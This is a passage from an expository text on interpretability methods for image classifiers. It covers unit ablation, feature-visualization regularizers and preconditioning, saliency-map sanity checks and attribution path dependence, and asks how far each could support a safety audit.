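Morcos and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. If selective units mattered more, deleting them would do more damage. For digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, selective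 units were again no more important than others.

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" (Morcos et al., 2018) concluded that methods that look for the best input for a single unit "may be misleading". This directly challenged feature visualization, a few months after the 2017 article "Feature Visualization".

Morcos and colleagues used a rather narrow idea of what makes a unit easy to interpret. As they pointed out, they measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as fur. Their selectivity index is also a poor guide to whether a unit has one meaning. If a fur unit averages 3 on each of 100 furry ImageNet classes and 0 on the other 900, μ_rest is about 0.3 and the selectivity is 0.82, which looks like strong specialization in one class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes an AlexNet unit that scored 0.94 although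 only a small proportion of its 100 most activating images came from the class it supposedly specialized in.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They agreed that deleting one unit barely changes overall accuracy and that selectivity doesn't predict the change, but they also measured the effect on each class separately. In an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they deleted a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

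When Zhou, Sun and colleagues deleted individual units in that layer, more than half of the deletions lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some large losses would occur by chance among 365 classes, but deleting random directions, as a control, did less concentrated damage. Deleting selective units also tended to cause larger losses on the worst-hit class.

The reply is more relevant to safety than the original result, because an auditor usually worries about a particular behavior rather than average accuracy. A network that fails badly on one of 365 kinds of input would look almost perfect if judged by average accuracy. The reply also gives some support to inspecting single units, since a unit that looks like a bed detector turned out to matter for recognizing rooms with beds.

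Networks may not need readable units to perform well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with an added penalty that increased or decreased selectivity. Reducing selectivity improved one network's accuracy by over 2 percent, and increasing it significantly reduced accuracy in every network they tried. If this holds more widely, developers who want the best performance have some reason to avoid selective units.

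### What an auditor would have to read

The first condition for certifying safety was that a unit keep the same meaning across images. By 2018 it was reasonable to doubt that neurons in general meet this condition, and to think that some directions might. A neuron-by-neuron check could miss a harmful concept because no single neuron represents it, just as neither A nor B represented cars. It could also raise a false alarm about a neuron whose unusual mix of concepts the later layers easily separate.

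Directions are also harder to inspect completely than channels. A person can look at every channel in InceptionV1 in a working day, but there is no finite list of directions to work through. The 832 channels of mixed4e form 345,696 pairs, and looking at one equal mixture of each pair for five seconds would take about 60 working days. That would cover only one layer and leave out all unequal mixtures and all mixtures of three or more channels, and Fong and Vedaldi found that some concepts need dozens of channels. Without a way to identify the meaningful directions, an auditor couldn't tell what share of them the inspection had covered.

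Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that, in a large language model, randomly chosen neurons were significantly less interpretable than directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to identify such directions. Arora and colleagues, however, found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of a language model's ability to match verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are". This account was as compact as one using sparse autoencoder directions. They read the activations right after the step that acts on each neuron separately, where the neuron axes should be special, and needed about 100 times fewer neurons than when they read the layer's output. But they chose the behavior in advance, which an auditor trying to rule out unknown behaviors can't do.

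## How the choice of regularizer changes the picture

The picture comes from the same kind of search whether a researcher studies one neuron or a combination of many, and in both cases it depends on the regularizer. Two people studying the same unit of the same network with different regularizers can get quite different pictures.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares seven published methods, each with its own regularizer, on output units of the same network, CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. For "bell pepper", several methods produced pieces of pepper scattered over the image, while others came closer to a whole object with natural colors. The paper uses classes that earlier papers had printed, so the classes were not chosen to exaggerate the contrast.

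### Why the plain search gives noise

Without a regularizer, the search produces an image full of high-frequency noise, which changes sharply from one pixel to the next and looks like television static. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert called it a "neural network optical illusion" and found that carefully tuning the step size did not get rid of it. When they ran the search for long enough, some of what the unit detects in real images also appeared, but the noise still dominated.

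A search that produces static has still succeeded, because the unit responds strongly to the static. For example, Nguyen and colleagues optimized an image for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, though a person sees only noise in it.

If the derivative of a neuron's activation with respect to each of the 150,528 values in an InceptionV1 input has size 0.01 and a random sign, then moving every value by 0.01 in its favorable direction raises the activation by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, as long as the derivatives stay roughly constant. Brightening a large smooth patch raises it far less, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

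Adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of from noise, changes too small to notice can make the network classify it as an ostrich. Training does little to prevent this because it adjusts the network's responses to photographs, which hardly ever contain such patterns. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, described image classifiers as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train them.

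In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced part of the noise to strided convolutions, layers whose detectors skip pixels as they move across the image. A detector that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixel 3 twice and pixel 4 once. When the computer works backward to calculate each pixel's derivative, which measures how much that pixel matters, pixel 3 receives twice as many contributions as pixel 4. In two dimensions the ratio grows to four to one, and the derivatives form a checkerboard pattern.

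Pooling layers have a related effect. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small group, so only the pixels behind that activation receive a derivative. Odena and colleagues believed this caused a second, less orderly kind of noise they observed. They suggested that such uneven derivatives might make adversarial examples worse, but had not investigated it. A year later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they still did not fully understand why the patterns form.

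How much information a regularizer discards depends on what caused the static. If the static only reflects how the windows overlap, removing it loses almost nothing about what the unit learned, but if the unit learned to use fine patterns, removing them hides part of what it does. A person can't tell which is the case by looking at the static.

### Subtracting a penalty

The usual remedy is to look for the image with the best balance of activation and plausibility:

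x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from some standard. At each step the computer changes the image to raise a(x) while keeping R(x) low.

A common penalty is total variation, which measures how much neighboring pixels differ. For a black and white image with the value x(v, u) in row v and column u, it is

R(x) = Σ [ (x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))² ]^(β/2)

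where the sum runs over all pixels and β is an exponent that the researcher sets. Mahendran and Vedaldi also divide by the size of the image and by a typical difference between pixels. For a single row of pixels, the formula just adds up the differences, each raised to the power β:

| Row of four pixels | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating: 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sharp edge: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
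| Gradual ramp: 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Both versions penalize the alternating row most, as intended. But with β = 2, the penalty for a sharp edge is three times that for a ramp, so the search tends to produce blurred edges. With β = 1, the two penalties are equal, so the regularizer does not favor ramps over sudden jumps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found unwanted spikes in their images at β = 1. Higher values removed the spikes but blurred the image, and the two researchers settled on β = 2.

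*Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a theoretical treatment of these penalties, calls total variation a "natural and unbiased prior". It is unbiased in that it doesn't favor dogs over cars, but it does favor smooth images over detailed ones, which can hide the detail that some units detect.

An invented neuron shows the effect exactly. It computes a + 3b, where a is the strength of a smooth pattern in the image and b is the strength of a fine one. Without a penalty there is no best image, because strengthening either pattern always raises the activation. With a penalty of (a² + b²)/2, the best image is the one where a slight increase in either pattern adds as much penalty as activation, which gives a = 1 and b = 3. If the penalty on the fine pattern is ten times as heavy, b must satisfy 3 = 10b, so b = 0.3.

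| Neuron | Penalty | Best image | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 3b | (a² + b²)/2 | a = 1, b = 3 | 10 |
| a + 3b | (a² + 10b²)/2 | a = 1, b = 0.3 | 1.9 |
| a + 0.3b | (a² + b²)/2 | a = 1, b = 0.3 | 1.09 |

The first two rows show the same neuron, but its picture changes from mostly fine to mostly smooth. The third row shows a more serious problem, because its neuron responds a tenth as strongly to the fine pattern as the neuron in the second row, yet the two pictures are identical. In this toy case, a viewer who knows the penalty can work back to the right neuron, but a real network is not a simple sum, so there is no such easy correction.

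There is still a good argument for the heavier penalty. Nguyen and colleagues treat a regularizer as a statement about which images are likely. The penalty (a² + 10b²)/2 then implies that the fine pattern typically has a strength of about 0.32 and the smooth one a strength of 1. If photographs are like that, the neuron will never receive an image with b = 3, and the smoother picture is closer to what it normally receives. Even then, the smoother picture understates the fine pattern. In a typical image the fine pattern contributes 3 × 0.32 = 0.96 to the activation and the smooth one contributes 1, so they matter about equally, but the picture shows the fine one at less than a third of the smooth one's strength.

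### What each kind of regularizer can remove

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sorted the regularizers then in use into frequency penalties, robustness to transformations, and learned priors.

A frequency penalty reduces fine detail directly, either through a term such as total variation or by blurring the image slightly at every step. Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2016 that total variation alone gave fairly good pictures. But edges and fine textures are high-frequency too, so the penalty suppresses them along with the noise. The picture of the mixed4a unit that responds to fur would presumably be worse, since fur with the hairs smoothed away is just a brown patch. A bilateral filter, which blurs flat areas and preserves edges, helps a little.

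Transformation robustness favors images that still activate the unit after small random shifts, rotations and changes of size. Stripes one pixel wide invert when the image moves by one pixel, whereas stripes 50 pixels wide hardly change, so random shifts suppress the finest patterns. Olah tested this with DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever a layer detects in an image. The artifacts were severe when the image stayed in a fixed position, and moving it at every step reduced them. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that shifting also produced larger and crisper shapes in the picture for AlexNet's "tree frog" output.

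This kind of regularizer filters out patterns that work only at one exact position, size or angle. That matters little for photographs of animals, which vary in all three. It would matter more if, for example, scanning software had added a thin border to every training image of one class and the network had learned to rely on it.

A learned prior replaces these rules of thumb with a model of real images. The version that Nguyen and colleagues describe uses a generator, a second network that draws an image G(h) from a code h of 4,096 numbers. They trained it on ImageNet photographs, to redraw each one from the activations it produced in CaffeNet. The search then adjusts the code and leaves the pixels to the generator:

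h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

The result can only be an image that the generator can draw. This removes the static and gives the most realistic pictures, but it can also exclude patterns that the unit uses. A learned prior can add things too, which a blur can't. In the bell pepper images, the scattered pieces might mean that the network learned to look only for shiny green skin, or they might appear because a search that changes pixels one by one adds local detail more easily than it builds a whole vegetable. A generator that draws one whole pepper doesn't settle this, because it learned from photographs of whole peppers.

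Nguyen and colleagues had some evidence that their generator does not simply overwrite what the classifier learned. When they trained CaffeNet on images with the color channels swapped and visualized its units with the generator, the pictures came out in the swapped colors. The generator could also produce blurred and cut-up images when the network responded to them. These results are reassuring about color and sharpness, but they are weaker evidence on whether the generator adds a familiar object next to another one. Nguyen and colleagues still warned that a powerful prior makes misleading pictures more likely. Four years later, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) repeated that the generator's contribution is hard to separate from that of the network under study.

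### The trade-off, and the dumbbells with arms

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged these options on a spectrum, from search with no regularizer, which gives adversarial noise, to dataset examples, which are real by definition. They wrote that weak regularization "avoids misleading correlations, but is less connected to real use". Strong regularization gives more realistic images but risks misleading correlations. They said that with learned priors, which sit near the strong end, it may be unclear what came from the model and what came from the prior.

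A weak regularizer can make it easier to tell what a classifier has learned. In 2015, visualizations of dumbbells showed muscular arms attached to them. Because the regularizer was so crude, the arms almost certainly came from the classifier. Mordvintsev and colleagues presented this as a case where visualization can help correct a training mishap.

The same arms would have been much weaker evidence in a picture from a generator. Nguyen and colleagues trained their generator on ImageNet, so if most ImageNet dumbbells come with an arm, the generator has learned that too and may draw the arm whether or not the classifier responds to it. A photograph of a weightlifter would be weaker evidence still. More realistic methods produce pictures that are easier to read but less useful as evidence of this kind of fault.

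Learned priors can also reveal faults when something that ought to be in the picture is missing. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". They got branches and trees with no birds, though the generator can draw birds well enough. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph that the network had captioned correctly, and the new caption still mentioned a bird. The network had apparently learned to associate branches with birds, and this test confirmed what the generated images had suggested.

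### Preconditioning and the published recipe

In its note on contributions, *Feature Visualization* describes preconditioning as probably its biggest technical contribution. Preconditioning changes the path the search takes but not its objective.

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert rescaled the waves so that every frequency carried equal energy, then let the search adjust their strengths instead of the pixels. A step of a given size then changes the broad waves much more than the fine ones. The red, green and blue values of a photograph also tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers measured this correlation in the training images and removed it from the search.

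A change of coordinates does not move the peaks of the objective, so in principle a search that runs long enough ends at a peak either way. For the earlier neuron a + 3b with the light penalty (a² + b²)/2, an ordinary search that starts from a blank image with a step size of 0.1 reaches a = 0.65 and b = 1.95 after 10 steps. Preconditioning slows the search's progress on fine patterns, which is roughly like slowing all movement in b by a factor of ten. With that change, the search reaches a = 0.65 and b = 0.29 after 10 steps. After 100 steps b is 1.90, and after 500 it is 2.98, which is nearly the same best image as before. The picture is therefore mostly smooth if the search stops at 10 steps, much as if the penalty had been heavier, and becomes mostly fine if the search continues.

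This toy objective has a single peak, but a real network's objective has many. The early steps may determine which peak the search climbs, and in that case running the search longer won't undo the effect.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also affects which image it finds. The ordinary search kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was still heading toward a better result, which preconditioning might simply reach sooner. Yet when they switched off every other regularizer, preconditioning seemed to reduce the noise by itself, whereas a pure speed-up should have produced the noise sooner. The searches behind the article's pictures may not have finished, so the number of steps could also have had some regularizing effect.

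For most of those pictures they combined preconditioning with random transformations. They set Adam's learning rate to 0.05, and at each of the 2,560 steps they did the following:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Resize it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
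5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The recipe has no learned prior and no total-variation penalty, so its regularization is relatively weak. This makes its pictures better evidence, because none of the six steps contains any information about cats or wheels. The released code also lets other people check the pictures or change the settings.

Nguyen and colleagues note that networks of different depths often need different visualization settings. According to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, earlier methods had not produced interpretable pictures for larger, newer networks such as ResNets, and its own method builds on a similar kind of preconditioning. So when an auditor gets unreadable pictures from a new network, the units may be hard to interpret, or the settings may be wrong.

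### Unfaithful, or only partial?

A picture that depends on the regularizer can still be a true picture of the unit. Every optimized image is an actual input, so anyone can run it through the network and read off the activation. If the activation is high, the unit does respond strongly to that image, whatever method produced it. Both pictures of a + 3b raise the neuron's activation, one to 10 and the other to 1.9.

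A viewer who saw only the smoother picture and took it to be complete would probably conclude, wrongly, that the neuron detects a smooth pattern and ignores detail. Erasing the faint fine pattern from that picture lowers the activation by nearly half, from 1.9 to 1. The gap between 1.9 and 10 also suggests that the picture leaves out something the neuron responds to. Neither check requires knowing the neuron's formula, and both would work on a real network.

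Penalties and random transformations mostly remove things from a picture, and what they remove is fairly predictable, so a viewer who knows the method knows that fine detail is underrepresented. Learned priors are a bigger problem because they can also add objects that the unit doesn't respond to, which misleads even a viewer who remembers that the picture is incomplete. Erasing parts of the picture one at a time and measuring the activation again should expose these objects too, though it takes more work than looking.

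A partial picture is often good enough for finding faults, as the dumbbell pictures were, but its omissions are much more serious when certifying a model, because they are not random. Regularizers remove the fine patterns that an attacker would use to make a classifier mistake a bus for an ostrich. An auditor could study regularized pictures of all 5,488 channels in InceptionV1 and see no trace of this weakness. Unregularized pictures, which look like static, are useless for describing what a unit detects in photographs, but they do show the weakness.

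### Tuning by eye

Researchers usually judge a regularizer by whether the pictures look good, and some critics thought this undermined feature visualization as a whole. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, published in the same month as *Feature Visualization*, argued that regularization is already an interpretation, because it translates the unit's response into something resembling a natural image before anyone looks at the picture. What the network represents may have no such equivalent. He recommended not using single images to represent a model's internal state, and using many images if people need an intuitive view.

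His main example came from Gabriel Goh, who in 2016 applied the generator method to a Yahoo classifier that separates pornographic images from workplace-safe ones. The images that scored as least pornographic showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Goh concluded that Yahoo had most likely used such scenes as negative examples in training. The guess is plausible, but Yahoo had released the model without its training data, so outsiders could not check it. It is also hard to say how much of the scenery came from the generator.

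Around 2021, an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on explaining AI, criticized the method more sharply. While the computer adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, the researchers adjust the objective and its settings until the pictures make sense to them. Psychologists know that trying different analyses until one gives a significant result does not test a hypothesis. Similarly, pictures that people have tuned to be intelligible can't test whether the units are intelligible. The essay accepts feature visualization as exploratory research, and concludes that it shows the most intelligible side of what a unit does.

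*Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) reports that simple optimization gave pictures without insight, so the researchers tried various regularizers and settings "to obtain meaningful feature visualizations". Most people can tell when a dog detector's picture has gone wrong, but it is far less obvious what a network's picture of a brain disorder should look like. Tuning until the result seems meaningful could hide that the network relies on something else, such as a quirk of the scanner.

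Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert would probably concede a good deal of this, since they wrote that useful pictures require "some kind of prior, regularizer, or constraint". They could reply that they tuned one recipe for all units, so the differences between pictures, such as fur for one channel and balls for another, must come from the network. They also compared pictures with photographs. If a picture suggests that a channel responds to fur, a photograph of a cat that fails to activate it, or of a spoon that does, is evidence against that reading. Unit 55 also helps their case, because they published a picture of it that mixed cats with cars even though they had every incentive to produce pictures that make sense.

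This reply seems right about individual units and the differences between them. It is less convincing about the general claim that networks are full of readable features, because a recipe chosen because it makes readable pictures will tend to produce them. The reply also depends on the discarded patterns playing no part in how the network handles real photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that the noise seems to activate neurons in ways "that don't occur in real life", but according to the essay, nobody has conclusively shown this. The essay cites *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that classifiers pick up patterns that people can't perceive but that help predict the right label. If this argument is right, the regularizer removes some of what the network uses to answer correctly.

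Researchers can avoid part of the problem by judging the pictures on something other than their looks. For example, they can test how well people who have seen the pictures predict a unit's response to new photographs, as later experiments did.

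## How the 2018 interpretability article judged its own reliability

Four months after *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which lists reasons to doubt its own methods in a section near the end titled "How Trustworthy Are These Interfaces?" The interfaces are interactive diagrams of how InceptionV1 handles a photograph. They use a "semantic dictionary", which lists the units that fire, strongest first, and shows a feature visualization in place of each unit's number. They also use attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributed to the network's answer.

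Such a diagram misleads its user if the picture doesn't match what the unit detects or the credit given to the unit doesn't match what it contributed. Olah and colleagues discussed both problems.

### Whether neurons keep their meaning

Using a semantic dictionary requires assuming that a neuron means roughly the same thing in every image and that its picture shows this meaning accurately. Olah and colleagues thought this held for many neurons in InceptionV1, and they had checked it in three ways. They made the pictures without a learned prior, so whatever appears in a picture is there because it affects how strongly the neuron fires. They also looked at a range of real images that make the neuron fire, and used the diversity term to search for different images that make it fire.

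Each check is incomplete. Pictures made without a learned prior still lack the fine detail that random shifts remove. Real images contain that detail, but they show only what somebody has photographed. A search for further meanings can miss one, as it apparently did with Nguyen and colleagues' diver-and-turtle unit.

All three checks also depend on people judging images by eye. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that many neurons seem to correspond to meaningful ideas and that many others have a less clean meaning, but it doesn't count either group. Some neurons in the second group respond to a mixture of ideas, such as "cat" and "car". Olah and colleagues called these neurons "poly-semantic", the first use of the word in these articles. The cat and car example is evidently unit 55.

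The 2018 article suggested that an interface could show several diverse pictures for a polysemantic neuron instead of one. A user would then see cats, foxes and cars next to unit 55 and could check which of them appeared in the part of the photograph where it fired. This works less well if the neuron has another meaning that none of the pictures shows.

The other remedy was to rotate the semantic dictionary so that each entry is a direction with a single meaning instead of a neuron. This would remove the cause of the problem, but how to find such directions was still an open question.

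### Detectors that are not flawless

Olah and colleagues also acknowledged that adversarial examples can fool the features inside a network as well as the whole network. They wrote that features "do not need to be flawless detectors" for it to be useful to think of them that way, and that it can be interesting to find out when a detector misfires.

This seems right for exploring a model. The fur unit's misfire on a spoon, for example, was useful evidence about what the unit detects. An engineer who wants to know why a network mistook a spoon for a dog can start with an imperfect label and test it on more photographs.

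Certifying that a network is safe is more demanding than exploring it, because many labels have to be right at once. A label with a 99 percent chance of being right is very good for exploration. But if a safety argument relies on 50 such labels and their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent.

Even for certification, a detector does not have to be flawless. Engineers rely on smoke alarms that sometimes fail, because they know roughly how often this happens and can install a second alarm. An auditor could use an imperfect fur detector in the same way if its error rate were known and stayed the same when the model was in use. Nobody had measured such rates for the units of InceptionV1, and a rate measured on ordinary photographs would not hold against someone who designs images to fool the detector.

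### Shifting the input by a constant

Olah and colleagues wrote that recent work suggested many current attribution techniques were unreliable, and that one might even wonder whether the idea of attribution was "fundamentally flawed". A study in their reference list supports this concern. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks that do exactly the same thing and checked whether saliency methods produced the same maps for both.

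The first network classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and had three layers of 1,024 neurons. Its input pixels ranged from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second network received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so its input pixels ranged from −1 to 0. A first-layer neuron computes w · x + b, where w is its weights, x is the image and b is a constant called the bias. Changing the bias to b − w · m exactly cancels a shift m added to every image. The two networks therefore have the same weights and activations and give the same answers, with 98.3 percent accuracy.

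One of the methods they tested multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, the rate at which the class score rises with that pixel. If this rate is 0.5 for two pixels, the credits are:

| Pixel | Value in network 1 | Credit | Value in network 2 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, part of the digit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, background | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first network the digit gets the credit, and in the second the background does, although nothing about the decision has changed.

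The gradient alone gave identical maps for both networks, as did Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference image, chosen by the user, to the actual image. With an all-black reference the maps were identical, because black shifts along with the data, but with a reference of all zeros they differed.

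Kindermans and colleagues used this weakness to make the heat map show a picture of their choice. To make gradient times input produce a heat map s for an image x, they set the shift to m = s / gradient − x. Multiplying the shifted image x + m by the gradient then gives s. They used a hand-drawn cat as s and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The resulting heat maps showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Integrated gradients also failed with both reference images.

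Few developers would plant a cat in a saliency map, and anyone looking at the map would notice it. But Kindermans and colleagues pointed out that people could not easily spot a similar distortion in a network for sound or text. Later researchers also distorted maps by changing the model itself. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a study that fine-tuned a model to make its saliency maps unreliable.

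Olah and colleagues used nearly the same formula as gradient times input, but applied it to units in hidden layers instead of pixels. This test could not have affected their maps, because the two networks have identical hidden activations. Zero also has a natural meaning in a hidden layer, since it is what a neuron outputs when it does not fire.

### Randomizing weights and labels

Seven months after the article, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which set a test that was harder to pass. They reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network learned should change when that learning is erased. Justin Gilmer had been the acting editor of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and Julius Adebayo had worked on the constant-shift study.

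In one test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, with random ones. It started at the output and worked down through 17 blocks, comparing the new saliency map with the original after each block. A second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

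Guided BackProp's maps hardly changed, however many of the network's blocks Adebayo and colleagues randomized. A map that looks the same for a trained and a random network would presumably look the same for a safe and an unsafe one too, so an auditor could learn nothing about safety from it. The gradient passed the test, as did GradCAM, which sums the activations of the last convolutional layer's channels, weighting each channel by its average gradient.

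When gradient times input and integrated gradients were applied to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the pattern of positive and negative credits stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. A person looking at the outline would probably think the map still worked.

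To pass the constant-shift test, a method has to give the same map for both networks, whereas to pass the randomization test it has to give a different one:

| Method | Constant shift, Kindermans and colleagues | Random weights, Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Passes |
| Guided BackProp | Passes | Fails |
| Gradient times input | Fails | Outline stays, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on the reference image | Outline stays, signs change |
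| GradCAM | Not tested | Passes |

Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Because edges usually outline the object in a photograph, a viewer can easily mistake them for the network's reasons. Olah and colleagues had cleaned up their own maps over image positions to keep noise from dominating the display. They replaced the gradient of max pooling with a smoother version and cancelled the checkerboard patterns. They disclosed both changes, but the maps no longer show exactly the network's gradient.

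GradCAM is the closest of these methods to the one in the 2018 article, because both multiply hidden activations by gradients. GradCAM passed the tests that Adebayo and colleagues ran, which gives some support for applying attribution to hidden layers. The support is limited because, on one of their similarity measures, GradCAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided BackProp's did.

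*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later questioned the randomization test. Yona and Greenfeld pointed out that a digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a correct map might highlight it for both a trained and a random network. They built tasks in which the correct map had to differ between the two. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to label only the object from one group of classes. Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for networks without that training. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that a map must depend on the model, but concluded that this requirement may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

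*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of noise do very well on the randomization test because two noisy maps don't look alike. A good map should also stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, changing the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output. Binder and colleagues also replaced patches of photographs with blurred copies and measured how the output changed. Guided BackProp predicted these changes substantially better than the gradient or integrated gradients.

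The criticism does not justify judging maps by how they look. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, still describes visual inspection as insufficient, and adds that the results of tests that alter parts of an image depend on the size of the parts and on what replaces them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. An auditor who wants to show that a map is faithful therefore has to choose a measure first, and the result may depend on that choice.

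### Path dependence

Olah and colleagues also raised a more basic objection to attribution. When a network's output depends on a combination of inputs, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit among them.

For the function f(x, y) = x · y, the credit each input gets depends on the path the inputs take. Suppose both start at 0 and end at x = 2 and y = 3, where the output is 6. If x rises first, the output stays at 0 until y rises, so y gets all the credit. If y rises first, x gets all the credit. If both rise together in a straight line, x = 2t and y = 3t as t goes from 0 to 1. The credit for x is then the integral of 3t · 2 over t, which is 3, and y also gets 3.

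| Path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | Credit for x | Credit for y |
|---|---|---|
| x first, then y | 0 | 6 |
| y first, then x | 6 | 0 |
| Both together | 3 | 3 |

The credits along each path add up to the whole output, so their sum cannot show which path is right. The simple method in the 2018 article, which multiplies each activation by its gradient, does not use a path. It gives x a credit of 2 · 3 = 6 and y a credit of 3 · 2 = 6, so the credits total 12 when the output is 6.

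One argument for the straight line is a proof in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But averaging over all possible orders of the inputs also treats such inputs alike, and it can give a different answer. For example, the function min(x, y) returns the smaller of two numbers. When x = 1 and y = 3, the straight line gives x all the credit because x is always smaller, while averaging gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, including Qiqi Yan, who later reviewed *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, called preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

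"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" identified a problem with relying on the gradient at a single point. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the method in the 2018 article would attribute nothing to x, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. In the same way, the method could miss an ear detector's contribution to a "dog" score that has already levelled off.

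Olah and colleagues suggested that an interface could show users how much an attribution depends on the path. They thought this dependence was of little concern between adjacent layers, because the relationship there is essentially linear. If a unit's total is 2a + 3b, then a contributes 2a whether it rises before or after b. The step that replaces negative totals with zero is an exception. If the output is max(0, a + b − 1), and a and b rise from 0 to 1 one after the other, the input that rises second gets all the credit.

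An auditor, however, usually wants to know why the network gave its final answer, and most layers are far from the output. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, attribution from the output to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to pixels, and they believed that path dependence was not a dominating concern. They gave no figures, and consistent attributions can still be wrong.

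*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the credits SHAP gave to 116 features inside a language model with what happened when the researchers changed those features directly. SHAP approximates an average over the orders in which inputs can be added. Its credits correlated only moderately with how much a feature mattered (0.26 to 0.28) and had almost no relation to the direction of the feature's effect. The test did not use an image classifier, but it shows that attribution to features inside a network can also go wrong.

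In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues addressed more generally whether the idea is flawed. They studied methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, whose credits add up to the change in output and which treat sums of models consistently. They proved that these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, even for fairly simple classes of model. They recommended stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For x · y, the question "How much did x contribute?" has several answers, so a more precise question would be "What happens if x becomes 0?", to which the only answer is that the output falls to 0.

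### What the summaries leave out

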